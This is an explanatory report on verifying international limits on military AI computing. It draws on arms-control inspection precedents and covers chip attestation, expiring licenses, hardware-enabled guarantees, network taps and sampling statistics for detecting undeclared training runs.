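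The Federation thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory anytime soon. It suggests "Cooperative Technical Means" instead, in which countries agree to count missile launchers and track bombers with satellites and other remote sensors. That could work for objects that an owner can display in the open, but hardly for AI chips, which have to stay inside a building with power and cooling.

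Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on November 19. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals. American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China has never accepted inspections like those under New START, so such inspections under a US-China AI agreement would be new to China.

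### The right to inspect anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including an undeclared military base. Neither INF nor New START gave its members this right. The host cannot refuse the inspection. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

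The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands and must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival. Inspectors can watch the exits while the two sides negotiate over access, which the host must provide within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Under the rules on managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is inside.

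Managed access also allows the host to cover computers and log them off. This hardly hinders a chemical weapons inspector, since the evidence is in tanks and pipes, but an inspector at a data center has come to check the computers themselves. The 108 hours would also be a problem. The host could not come close to finishing the 100-day standard run in that time, but it could delete every trace of one.

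No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of a site, could expect the accused state to request an inspection in return, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, yet investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017. Even then, other members used different procedures instead of requesting a challenge inspection. A right to inspect secret data centers might deter some cheating even if no one used it, but the convention offers little evidence that governments would use it.

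### Drawings, seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most of its inspections exclude material in military programs. Its inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they use methods that keep working after they leave.

Inspectors start by comparing the plant with its design drawings, which the government sends to their agency, preferably before construction begins. They check the plant as it goes up because a hidden pipe or room is much easier to spot before the concrete sets. They return during the plant's life to look for changes.

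Inspectors then count the material and seal it. A typical seal is a wire threaded through a container's lid, with its ends held in a numbered metal capsule. Nobody can open the lid without cutting the wire or damaging the capsule. Cameras in tamper-evident housings watch the places where someone might move the material. If the seals and recordings are intact on the next visit, inspectors can rely on the earlier count instead of repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

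An agreement called the Additional Protocol also lets inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. These visits, known as complementary access, help them look for activities a government has not declared.

Inspectors can easily lose track of equipment when monitoring is interrupted. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, including some in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and stocks. Removing a camera from a chip warehouse for six months would leave a similar gap, because returning inspectors could count only the chips still there and not those that had passed through.

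Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. One tool is the itemized inventory of nuclear material that each plant must file. A data center would list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list confidentially to the verifying body. Krawec considers the idea conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no body has the power to demand such a list. She attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what governments report with what inspectors measure and what the agency learns elsewhere.

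### Turning a secret measurement into yes or no

Sometimes an inspector needs to measure the secret object itself. A radiation detector can show whether a container holds a warhead, but the full reading would also reveal much about the warhead's design. An information barrier prevents this by enclosing the detector and its computer in a box that displays only an agreed answer, usually as a red or green light.

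The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries were considering placing plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection, some of it still in the shape of weapon parts. The planned device would measure radiation from a closed container and test whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. It would show a green light for each test the container passed and store none of the readings.

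American scientists demonstrated a similar system on a real weapon component for Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. Russia's weapons laboratory in Sarov demonstrated another in 2009. The technology was therefore fairly mature, but the governments never concluded the agreement that would have put it to use.

Both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host worries that it will record secrets, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a false pass. One remedy is to build several identical copies, so that the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart to check it. Inspectors can also test the device on samples whose contents both sides know.

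Another weakness of these three tests was that any large enough piece of weapon-grade plutonium would pass, so passing did not prove that the container held a real warhead. A stricter test compares the object with a warhead known to be genuine. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

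Their method sends neutrons through the object to a set of detectors behind it. Suppose 6,000 neutrons should reach a particular detector if the warhead is genuine. The host secretly loads that detector with 4,000 counts beforehand, so that the total comes to 10,000. It does the same for all the others, choosing each preload to reach the same total:

secret preload + neutrons through a genuine warhead = 10,000

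A genuine warhead therefore gives about 10,000 counts everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank image. Random variation is about 100 counts, the square root of 10,000. If the host has replaced some of the uranium with a material that lets 6,500 neutrons through, the detector shows 10,500 counts there. The excess of 500 is five times the normal variation.

The host might try to adjust the preload to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being tested. A host that prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of being caught at least once is 97%.

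Sébastien Philippe and colleagues built a version of this system and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used detectors in which neutrons form bubbles in a gel, with no electronics to hack, and tested them on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. The system could tell matching arrangements from different ones without revealing the pattern. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at MIT reported an experiment using high-energy X-rays, which make each isotope emit characteristic radiation. A metal foil, whose composition the inspector does not know, masks the reading. The MIT team could distinguish an object containing depleted uranium from hoaxes in which lead replaced some or all of it. Neither team used a real warhead, and both methods still need a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps one chosen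 at random from a deployed missile.

### A visit to a classified data center

No treaty has yet sent foreign inspectors into a classified AI data center, but existing practice suggests how a visit might go. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. They argue that more physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet.

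Suppose a host country declares that a military site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers, drawing about 20 megawatts. The host gives the inspectors scale drawings and an equipment list before they arrive. It then turns off screens, removes papers, and covers labels, data storage and encryption equipment. The racks, power cables and cooling pipes have to remain visible.

Inspectors first look for hidden rooms. They measure the building inside and out and compare the results with the drawings. If the outer wall is 120 meters long and the rooms behind it add up to 105 meters, the host has to explain the missing 15. Inspectors also trace the electricity and cooling, since hidden chips can't run without them. At a site with a declared load of 20 megawatts, a thousand hidden chips would need about 2 megawatts, or a tenth of that load. A 1% difference between the incoming supply and what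 the known equipment uses, or 0.2 megawatts, could power about 100 chips. A room with its own generators would not appear on the main meter, so inspectors would have to check fuel tanks and exhausts too.

Some locked rooms will have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors could choose a few locked rooms at random, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the host could cover the contents before opening the doors. If the host refuses to open a room, it might let inspectors measure the power and cooling supplied to that room.

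The inspectors then count the servers and open a random sample, because an empty case looks the same as a full one from outside. Each server they open is another chance to find a dummy, so the earlier formula for leaks applies. If the host has emptied 5% of its servers, removing about 500 chips, the inspectors must open 59 servers to have a 95% chance of finding a dummy. If it has emptied 1%, they must open about 300, which is nearly a quarter of the servers and much more disruptive.

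Seals would go on server cases, spare parts stores, unused network connections and emergency exits. Cameras would cover doors and the loading dock, pointing away from desks and screens. Photography could follow the INF Treaty's model for short-notice inspections, in which the escort took photographs at the inspectors' request with an instant camera and each side kept a print. Recordings from fixed cameras could stay on site in a box sealed by both sides until the next visit.

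Repairs would be a constant nuisance because technicians would have to break seals to replace failed chips, about ten a week if 5% fail each year. Technicians could put each broken chip in a sealed bin under a camera, and inspectors could later match the bin's contents to the repair log.

Gate monitoring would also be harder than at Votkinsk, where inspectors could ignore anything much smaller than a missile. The 1,250 servers, at about 130 kilograms each, would fit in 16 or 17 ten-ton truckloads. If technicians took only the chips, at perhaps 2 kilograms each with their heat sinks, two trucks could carry them. Inspectors would have to search almost every vehicle, and probably people's bags.

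Even a well-managed visit would give something away:

| What inspectors examine | What the host can cover | What they may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Security posts, unrelated rooms | Where an attack would do most damage |
| Servers and chips | Screens, stored data, labels | Chip model and total computing power |
| Network cables | Traffic, encryption equipment, destinations | Whether the chips are connected well enough for large training runs |
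| Doors and loading dock | Faces, documents | Shift patterns and the pace of repairs |

Serial numbers could reveal details such as which supplier or front company bought the chips. Inspectors' measuring devices might also contain hidden recorders. Under the INF Treaty, escorts examined inspectors' equipment at the border, and the treaty required secure storage that neither side could open alone. The AI Arsenal's buildings would all be SCIFs, where American rules normally forbid phones and cameras, so Washington would have to make exceptions for foreign inspectors or put the chips in a separately controlled area.

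### Separate buildings and movable containers

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. An inspector who has to cross a command bunker to reach the AI chips may learn more from the bunker than from the server hall. If the chips have their own building, entrance and power supply, the host has less to cover and fewer excuses to refuse access. The inspection boundaries on New START's drawings served a similar purpose, because they could enclose the missile buildings without including the whole base.

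Putting AI chips in a separate building is much cheaper if it is planned before construction. The Pentagon has not yet built the AI Arsenal, so it could still plan for inspections, while an agency that keeps AI chips in the same halls as its intelligence databases would have to move one or the other. A separate building also has a military drawback, because a rival would know exactly which building to bomb.

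Harack and colleagues also suggest putting data centers in containers that inspectors examine before the owner moves them to undisclosed locations. If each container held 400 chips, the 10,000-chip site would become 25 containers. Inspectors would count the chips at an agreed meeting place, seal the containers, and let the army take them away. Later they could name five at random and have the army bring them back. They would learn whether those containers were intact without learning where they had been. If the army had tampered with one container, inspectors would have a 20% chance of catching it at each recall.

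The containers would still need electricity, cooling and network connections, which may be manageable for the small field units the Pentagon also wants. The standard cluster of 116,000 chips would need 290 containers, and a site with enough power for all of them would be visible from space. The army could disperse the containers, but inspectors at the meeting place could not tell whether the army had connected them for one large training run. The inspectors would need equipment inside the containers that limited or recorded communication.

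### How a chip differs from a warhead

The best inspection methods depend on an object staying the same. A warhead has a certain mass, shape and mix of isotopes, and it is still a warhead a year later, so inspectors can measure it once, seal it and check the seal. A chip, however, can translate documents one day and help train a forbidden model the next without any change that an inspector could see. An information barrier could confirm the type of chip, but no physical signature separates a permitted chip from a forbidden one.

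Surprise inspections are also less useful for compute than for missiles. Moving a missile takes hours, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of arriving before it is gone. An operator can stop a training run and delete its files in much less time than inspectors need to drive from the airport. The finished model is equally hard to intercept. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so it fits on a drive smaller than a phone or can be sent over a fiber cable without passing the gate.

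Inspectors can confirm that a site holds 10,000 chips and that the host has not secretly added more, which sets an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done. At a site with 116,000 chips, inspectors also need evidence about the computations, from the chips themselves or from monitoring equipment around them.

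## Proof from the chip itself

Recent AI chips can provide some evidence about their own computations. Each contains a secret key and can use it to sign a statement, called an attestation, about its hardware and software. Cloud customers already request attestations before they send private data to a rented chip. A verifier could use the same feature at a secret site to check some of the host's claims without reading its data or code.

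### How attestation works

A digital signature depends on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The chip signs messages with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but the public key is no help in forging one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure for Nvidia's H100 chip, partly by intercepting the messages between the chip and its software. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI workloads, describes much the same sequence:

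1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has Nvidia's signature. It measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the firmware changes.
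3. The chip mixes its factory secret with these measurements to make a second private key, which it uses to sign reports. Different firmware would produce a different key.
4. The verifier checks a chain of certificates leading from the second key back to Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and its measurements, so the owner cannot reuse an old report.
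6. The verifier compares the measurements with the correct values, which Nvidia also publishes. A single mismatch means the chip fails.

According to Nvidia, a chip that passes is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists details that a customer receives, such as the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements matched. These details do not identify the model in the chip's memory or show how many operations the chip has done.

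The server's main processor, or CPU, can add to this by measuring the software it loads when a protected session starts. Together, the two attestations can then show that a server started with a program both states had approved. They do not cover anything the server loads later, including training data, unless the approved program records it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. A verifier would therefore need a separate location check. A genuine chip might even answer on behalf of a different machine. Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) included such relay and substitution attacks in a talk on open problems in attesting whole racks of equipment.

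The most important gap for arms control is that a verifier learns nothing about chips that never respond. A state could declare 10,000 military chips, all of which pass, and still have another 116,000 in an undeclared building. Attestation can help show that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete, so the verifier still needs the chip accounts described earlier. If those accounts include every chip's factory identity, the verifier can at least ask about specific missing chips.

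### Confidential computing in 2026

Chip makers sell attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide data from the machine's operator while the chip works on it. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The software company Red Hat (2026) says it was available on Hopper and Blackwell chips in May 2026, with the newer Rubin generation to follow. Baker and colleagues list Huawei and Google among the other designers that have built or announced versions.

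Not every server fully supports confidential computing. Gu and colleagues could protect only one H100 at a time, although their server had eight. Nvidia's previous rack systems use the Grace CPU, which does not support confidential computing. The company designed its Vera Rubin system to protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the links between them. The standard cluster of 116,000 chips would fill about 1,600 of these racks, and a verifier would have to combine the evidence from all of them.

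The protection slows a single server moderately. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on eight Blackwell chips with the protection on and off. The protection reduced performance by 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training, mostly because the chips had to encrypt the data they sent one another. With that training slowdown, the standard 100-day run would take 110 to 115 days. The paper did not measure traffic between servers, which a run of that size would need, or test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

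Customers buy confidential computing to stop others from seeing their work, which makes it an awkward tool for a verifier. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's detailed timing and profiling tools switch off in confidential mode to prevent leaks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly, so a monitoring device that relied on such access would work only if Nvidia changed the design.

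Proof from the chip is more useful when two states want to run an agreed test. One state supplies an encrypted model and the other encrypted test questions. The chip runs a program that both have examined and returns only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a test of a finished model does not show how much computing went into training it.

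### Recording a training run

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips record evidence of training. A chip would occasionally take a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and store a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short code that inspectors can later use to check that the data hasn't changed, but that doesn't reveal the data. The developer would keep the full snapshots and a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would read the codes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for data that matched them.

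The records would take up very little space. A chip that stored one 32-byte code a day would hold 3,200 bytes after a 100-day run. Training constantly changes a model's weights, so each day's code would be new. A chip that used one unchanged model for inference could record the same code every day.

A small sample would be enough to expose a large violation. Suppose a state says its 116,000 chips did only inference but used a tenth of them for a hidden training run. If inspectors read the records of 30 randomly chosen chips, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one that took part. If the state used only 1% of its chips, the chance falls to 26%.

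The state might still scramble the model in memory to make the snapshots hard to interpret, or invent a plausible training history for a run that never took place. Baker and colleagues treat both as unsolved problems. Re-running short parts of the declared training could expose some invented histories, but it would require a computer that both states trust.

Simpler versions of the idea already exist. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on software that uses the keys in CPUs and GPUs to sign a record of the code and data that went into a model. An owner can quickly install such software on chips that support it, but can also run other software that keeps no record. A treaty would therefore need chips that always start with recording turned on and show evidence of any attempt to disable it.

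### Licenses that expire

Another proposal would make a chip stop working, or slow down, unless it regularly received a new license, a signed message that the chip's firmware would verify. An auditor could withhold the next license until the owner provided evidence of compliance. Chips in a secret data center would eventually become useless, as long as they had the licensing firmware and the owner could not get around it.

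The length of the license determines how much computing a state could do before its chips stopped. If a state moved the standard cluster to a secret site just after receiving new licenses, it could complete 90% of a 10^27 FLOP run with 90-day licenses, or 30% with 30-day licenses. It could also save the partly trained model and finish it on other chips. Monthly licensing for the whole cluster would require about 1.4 million licenses a year. Computers could issue these automatically, but the system would need regular contact with every chip.

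Petrie and Aarne note that many Intel CPUs already contain a separate controller that supports licensing of the chip's features. They think chip makers might be able to add operating licenses to existing AI chips through a firmware update, which would be much faster than replacing the chips. The chip maker would have to cooperate, because the chips accept only firmware it has signed, and owners would have to install the update. A verifier could use attestation to check the firmware version on every declared chip, but an undeclared chip could keep running the old version.

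### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and everything connected to it. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. The processor can examine the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, compare them with an agreed rule, and sign the result. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the work.

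To verify a limit on training, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and send the total in encrypted form to the others. In the standard example, the cluster reaches 10^27 FLOP when its 116,000 chips have averaged about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP each. The verifier would receive only a signed statement that the combined total was below the limit. To check that an AI chip's reports were accurate, the guarantee processor could repeat a small part of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to check one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip.

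If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys, and it could destroy fuses so that the AI chip never worked again. States could use the system only to verify claims, or they could program it to block forbidden training runs. They could require several governments to approve any change to the rules. But the guarantee processor could not determine a user's purpose. An army could search for software flaws either to repair them or to attack a rival, and the computation might be identical.

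No complete FlexHEG system exists yet, though a prototype measures a chip's power use. IBM and Private Machines sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest rating under a US government standard. Nobody has shown publicly how well these would resist tampering by a state, and a version for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

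Building the function into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI work. If chip makers started now, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034.

| Function | Stage in 2026 | Time to reach most leading AI computing |
|---|---|---|
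| Attestation and confidential computing | On sale for Hopper and Blackwell chips | Depends on how soon owners replace servers without full support |
| Signed training records | Limited software versions | Quick to install on supported chips; longer if recording has to be permanent |
| Expiring licenses | Proposal for a firmware update | Faster than new hardware, if makers and owners cooperate |
| FlexHEG fitted to existing chips | Power-measuring prototype | Under two years to design and test one version, plus installation |
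| FlexHEG built into new chips | Proposed designs | 3.7 to 7.9 years after chip makers begin |

Governments could shorten the wait by replacing older chips early, at great expense. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023 alone. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

### Chips on military networks

Attestation is harder on air-gapped military networks, which have no internet connection, because the usual check contacts Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a version that does the comparison on the customer's own machine, but it still uses Nvidia's online services. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for isolated networks, Trust Outpost, which keeps the necessary records on site.

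Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use Trust Outpost, and an army on bad terms with Washington may be unable to get one. Its stored records can also go out of date. If a base last updated them a month ago, it would still accept a chip whose certificate Nvidia revoked last week.

Foreign inspectors could bring their random numbers to the base on a drive and take the signed reports away the same way. They would want the reports while they waited, because a host with a week to respond could switch its chips to approved software just before the chips signed.

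The reports would contain military information even if they revealed nothing about the models. Reports from 10,000 different chips would show that the site had at least 10,000 chips. Each chip's identity, like a serial number, might reveal who bought it. The driver version could show a rival which known security flaws the army had not yet fixed, and frequent reports could show when the machines were in use. Equipment at the site could keep some of this secret by combining the reports and releasing only one signed result, but the verifier would then have to trust that equipment too.

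Commanders would be even more worried about licenses. If a rival issued them every 30 days, it could refuse to renew them during a crisis, and the army would be unable to use its AI chips within a month. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the host state use a few known chips to approve its own licenses. The verifier could monitor those chips' communications, so it would know about every license but couldn't veto any. The host could keep spare approving chips in secure storage in case of sabotage.

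FlexHEG's designers address the same fear by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also describe rules that would permanently allow certain workloads. A chip on a base might still destroy itself by mistake after a fire, a power failure or a nearby explosion. Petrie and Aarne say such false alarms should be rare, but an army would want that tested before relying on the chips in a war.

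### When a rival makes the chip

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that makes the chip and issues its certificates. Nvidia does both and also publishes the correct measurements. If the US government secretly ordered Nvidia to certify a false key, an ordinary computer could use it to sign reports as if it were an Nvidia chip, and the chain of signatures would look valid to a Chinese verifier. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in a Chinese military data center.

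The owner of a foreign chip has the opposite worry, that the maker may have included a hidden way to spy on the chip or turn it off. There has long been similar speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

Advanced chips are too complicated for inspection to settle these doubts. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, and Rubin has 336 billion. To examine the circuits fully, engineers have to take the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it. They also need the original design for comparison, and chip companies treat their designs as trade secrets. Even if engineers have the scans and the design, matching the two is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

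States could destroy a random sample of chips in testing and use the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in a thousand. For the standard cluster that would be 116 chips, worth $5.8 million at $50,000 each. By the earlier formula for leaks, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and an almost 100% chance if there were 10,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a state that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but if a spy needed only one altered chip to steal a model, inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of testing it.

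A separate guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and its design could be public. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using two, one from each rival bloc, and requiring their results to match. Neither bloc could then forge a result alone, but either could shut down the chip by making its own processor disagree. The processors would also need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of the security system from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. International staff would have to watch the factories and random testing would have to continue, because some finished devices might not follow the design, even if it is sound.

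### China's questions to Nvidia

China publicly raised the fear of hidden controls on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

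Nvidia denied the allegation the following week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. It stated that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the statement was also aimed at American policymakers, whose proposals for tracking or disabling chips Nvidia called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's security chief and a former US government cybersecurity official.

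Neither the accusation nor Nvidia's denial settled whether the H20 had a backdoor. The dispute shows how Beijing might react to an American proposal for expiring licenses, which would openly let someone stop a chip. Verification without enforcement would be easier for China to accept, but it would still want evidence that the chips had no hidden functions.

### Protecting the chips from their owner

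Baker and colleagues note that independent researchers have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips, sometimes on small budgets. A state would have far more money and could work on its own chips in private, so an attestation from an unmonitored military site deserves less confidence than one from a monitored site.

Guards, cameras and seals reduce the risk because the state would have to tamper with many chips without anyone noticing. If altering a chip took one hour, 50 technicians working around the clock would need about 97 days to alter the standard cluster. Petrie and Aarne think even imperfect seals would make it hard to tamper secretly with a large share of a data center's chips. But this protection requires inspectors or their cameras inside the building, and many armies would like attestation because it might keep both out.

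## Checks placed around the chips

A state that doesn't trust its rival's AI chips can attach monitoring devices to the cables and power supplies around them. These devices can be far simpler than an AI chip, and technicians can add them to existing data centers. Baker and colleagues think this could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, although they expect it to have larger margins of error than security features inside the chips might eventually have.

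The most important device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records of trading. On a military network, a tap would copy secrets, so the verifier needs evidence of what passed through the cable without seeing the contents. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could work. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and nobody has built the whole system.

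### One record, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose an analyst at a declared military site asks a model to summarize an intercepted phone call. The request, the answer and the settings of the chips make up one record. Cankaya's design would handle it in eight steps:

1. The request and the answer pass through a monitored cable, the only connection between that group of chips and the outside. A tap copies the traffic without interpreting it.
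2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends it to the verifier by optical fiber. The hash is a cryptographic commitment, so it fixes the traffic without revealing the phone call.
3. A splitter in the fiber gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives. The host recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
4. The host keeps the readable traffic, called plaintext, and a log that matches each hash to a piece of work.
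5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them back through a one-way link as a challenge.
6. The host loads the matching plaintext, the model and the settings into a sealed group of computers. The group includes at least one computer that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
7. Each computer checks the plaintext against the hash, runs the model again, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It also tests whether the agreement allowed the work.
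8. If the computers agree, they release a verdict in a fixed format. For a clean record, this can be just the hash the verifier asked about.

Neither state has to trust a chip from the other. The parts that both must inspect are simple, such as the splitter, which can be two glass fibers fused together. The verifier can even use powerful chips it distrusts for the rerun. A small computer that it does trust sends them the request and compares their answer with the recorded one, which it withholds from the chips so that they can't fake a match.

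*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The host might hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the technical labels on each packet of data, so the paper's device releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the labels with random numbers. Both states contribute to each random number, and each commits to its part before seeing the other's.

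The verifier might also try to guess the plaintext. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash the whole vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or covering about 100 packets with each hash, which leaves too many combinations to try.

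The team estimates that a data center with 100,000 chips would produce at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of plaintext a year. Disks to store the plaintext would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. The team expects a small demonstration device to take a few engineers a few months.

### Keeping secrets on site or sending them to a neutral data center

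Harack and colleagues also separate collecting evidence from analyzing it. Their scheme would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center and run confidential checks in another data center that both states had verified. They consider placing that shared facility on neutral ground.

A neutral site would make it harder for the host to tamper with the verifier's computers, and states would have only one or a few facilities to guard. But rerunning the analyst's request there would take the model as well as the phone call, so an army would have to let a copy of one of its most valuable secrets leave its custody, even if it encrypted the copy for the journey. Scher and Thiergart note that a shared data center could in principle report only whether a declaration was correct. But they warn that by the time states need such an agreement, the information might be as sensitive as the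 location of nuclear weapons.

Cankaya prefers to keep the checks on site, so that secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The sealed computers might fill only three server racks, but a state with 40 military data centers would need 40 such installations. Each would handle unencrypted secrets on computers that a rival trusts, where a leak of even a few bits could matter.

| | On site | Neutral data center |
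|---|---|---|
| Model and plaintext | Stay in the host's building | Travel to the shared facility |
| Facilities to guard | One per data center | One or a few |
| Host's main worry | Rival equipment inside a secret site | Theft in transit or at the facility |
| Verifier's main worry | Tampering by the host | Guards who favor the host |

Baker and colleagues describe a way for the verifier and the host to share control of a site. The verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room. The host controls the outer room, where it can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit how much data goes out. An army would probably accept this arrangement more easily on its own base, while a neutral site would suit commercial models whose owners mainly fear theft by the host government.

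A zero-knowledge proof, like the one proposed for warheads, could eventually remove the need for either kind of room. The host would prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without giving the model to the verifier's computers. Cankaya's draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is slow, but 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Existing proofs don't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, which Cankaya considers an open problem.

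### How many records to check

The verifier can save computing by rerunning only a random sample. The earlier formula for leaks works here too. If a fraction *f* of the records is illicit and the verifier picks *n* of them at random:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are illicit and the verifier checks 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Records checked | 1% illicit | 0.1% illicit | 0.01% illicit |
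|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 300 checks reveal as much about a site with a billion records as about one with a million. If *n* checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that the illicit fraction is below about 3/*n*.

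By this measure, a large training run would be easy to catch. The standard run of 10^27 FLOP occupies its cluster for 100 days, or 27% of the year's computing. If every record represents the same amount of computing, ten random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one record from the run.

The formula assumes above all that the tap captured every record. A host planning a forbidden run would try to keep it out of the records, and if it succeeded, no number of checks would find the run. The formula also assumes that the host can't predict which records the verifier will choose, which is why the host commits to all of them first.

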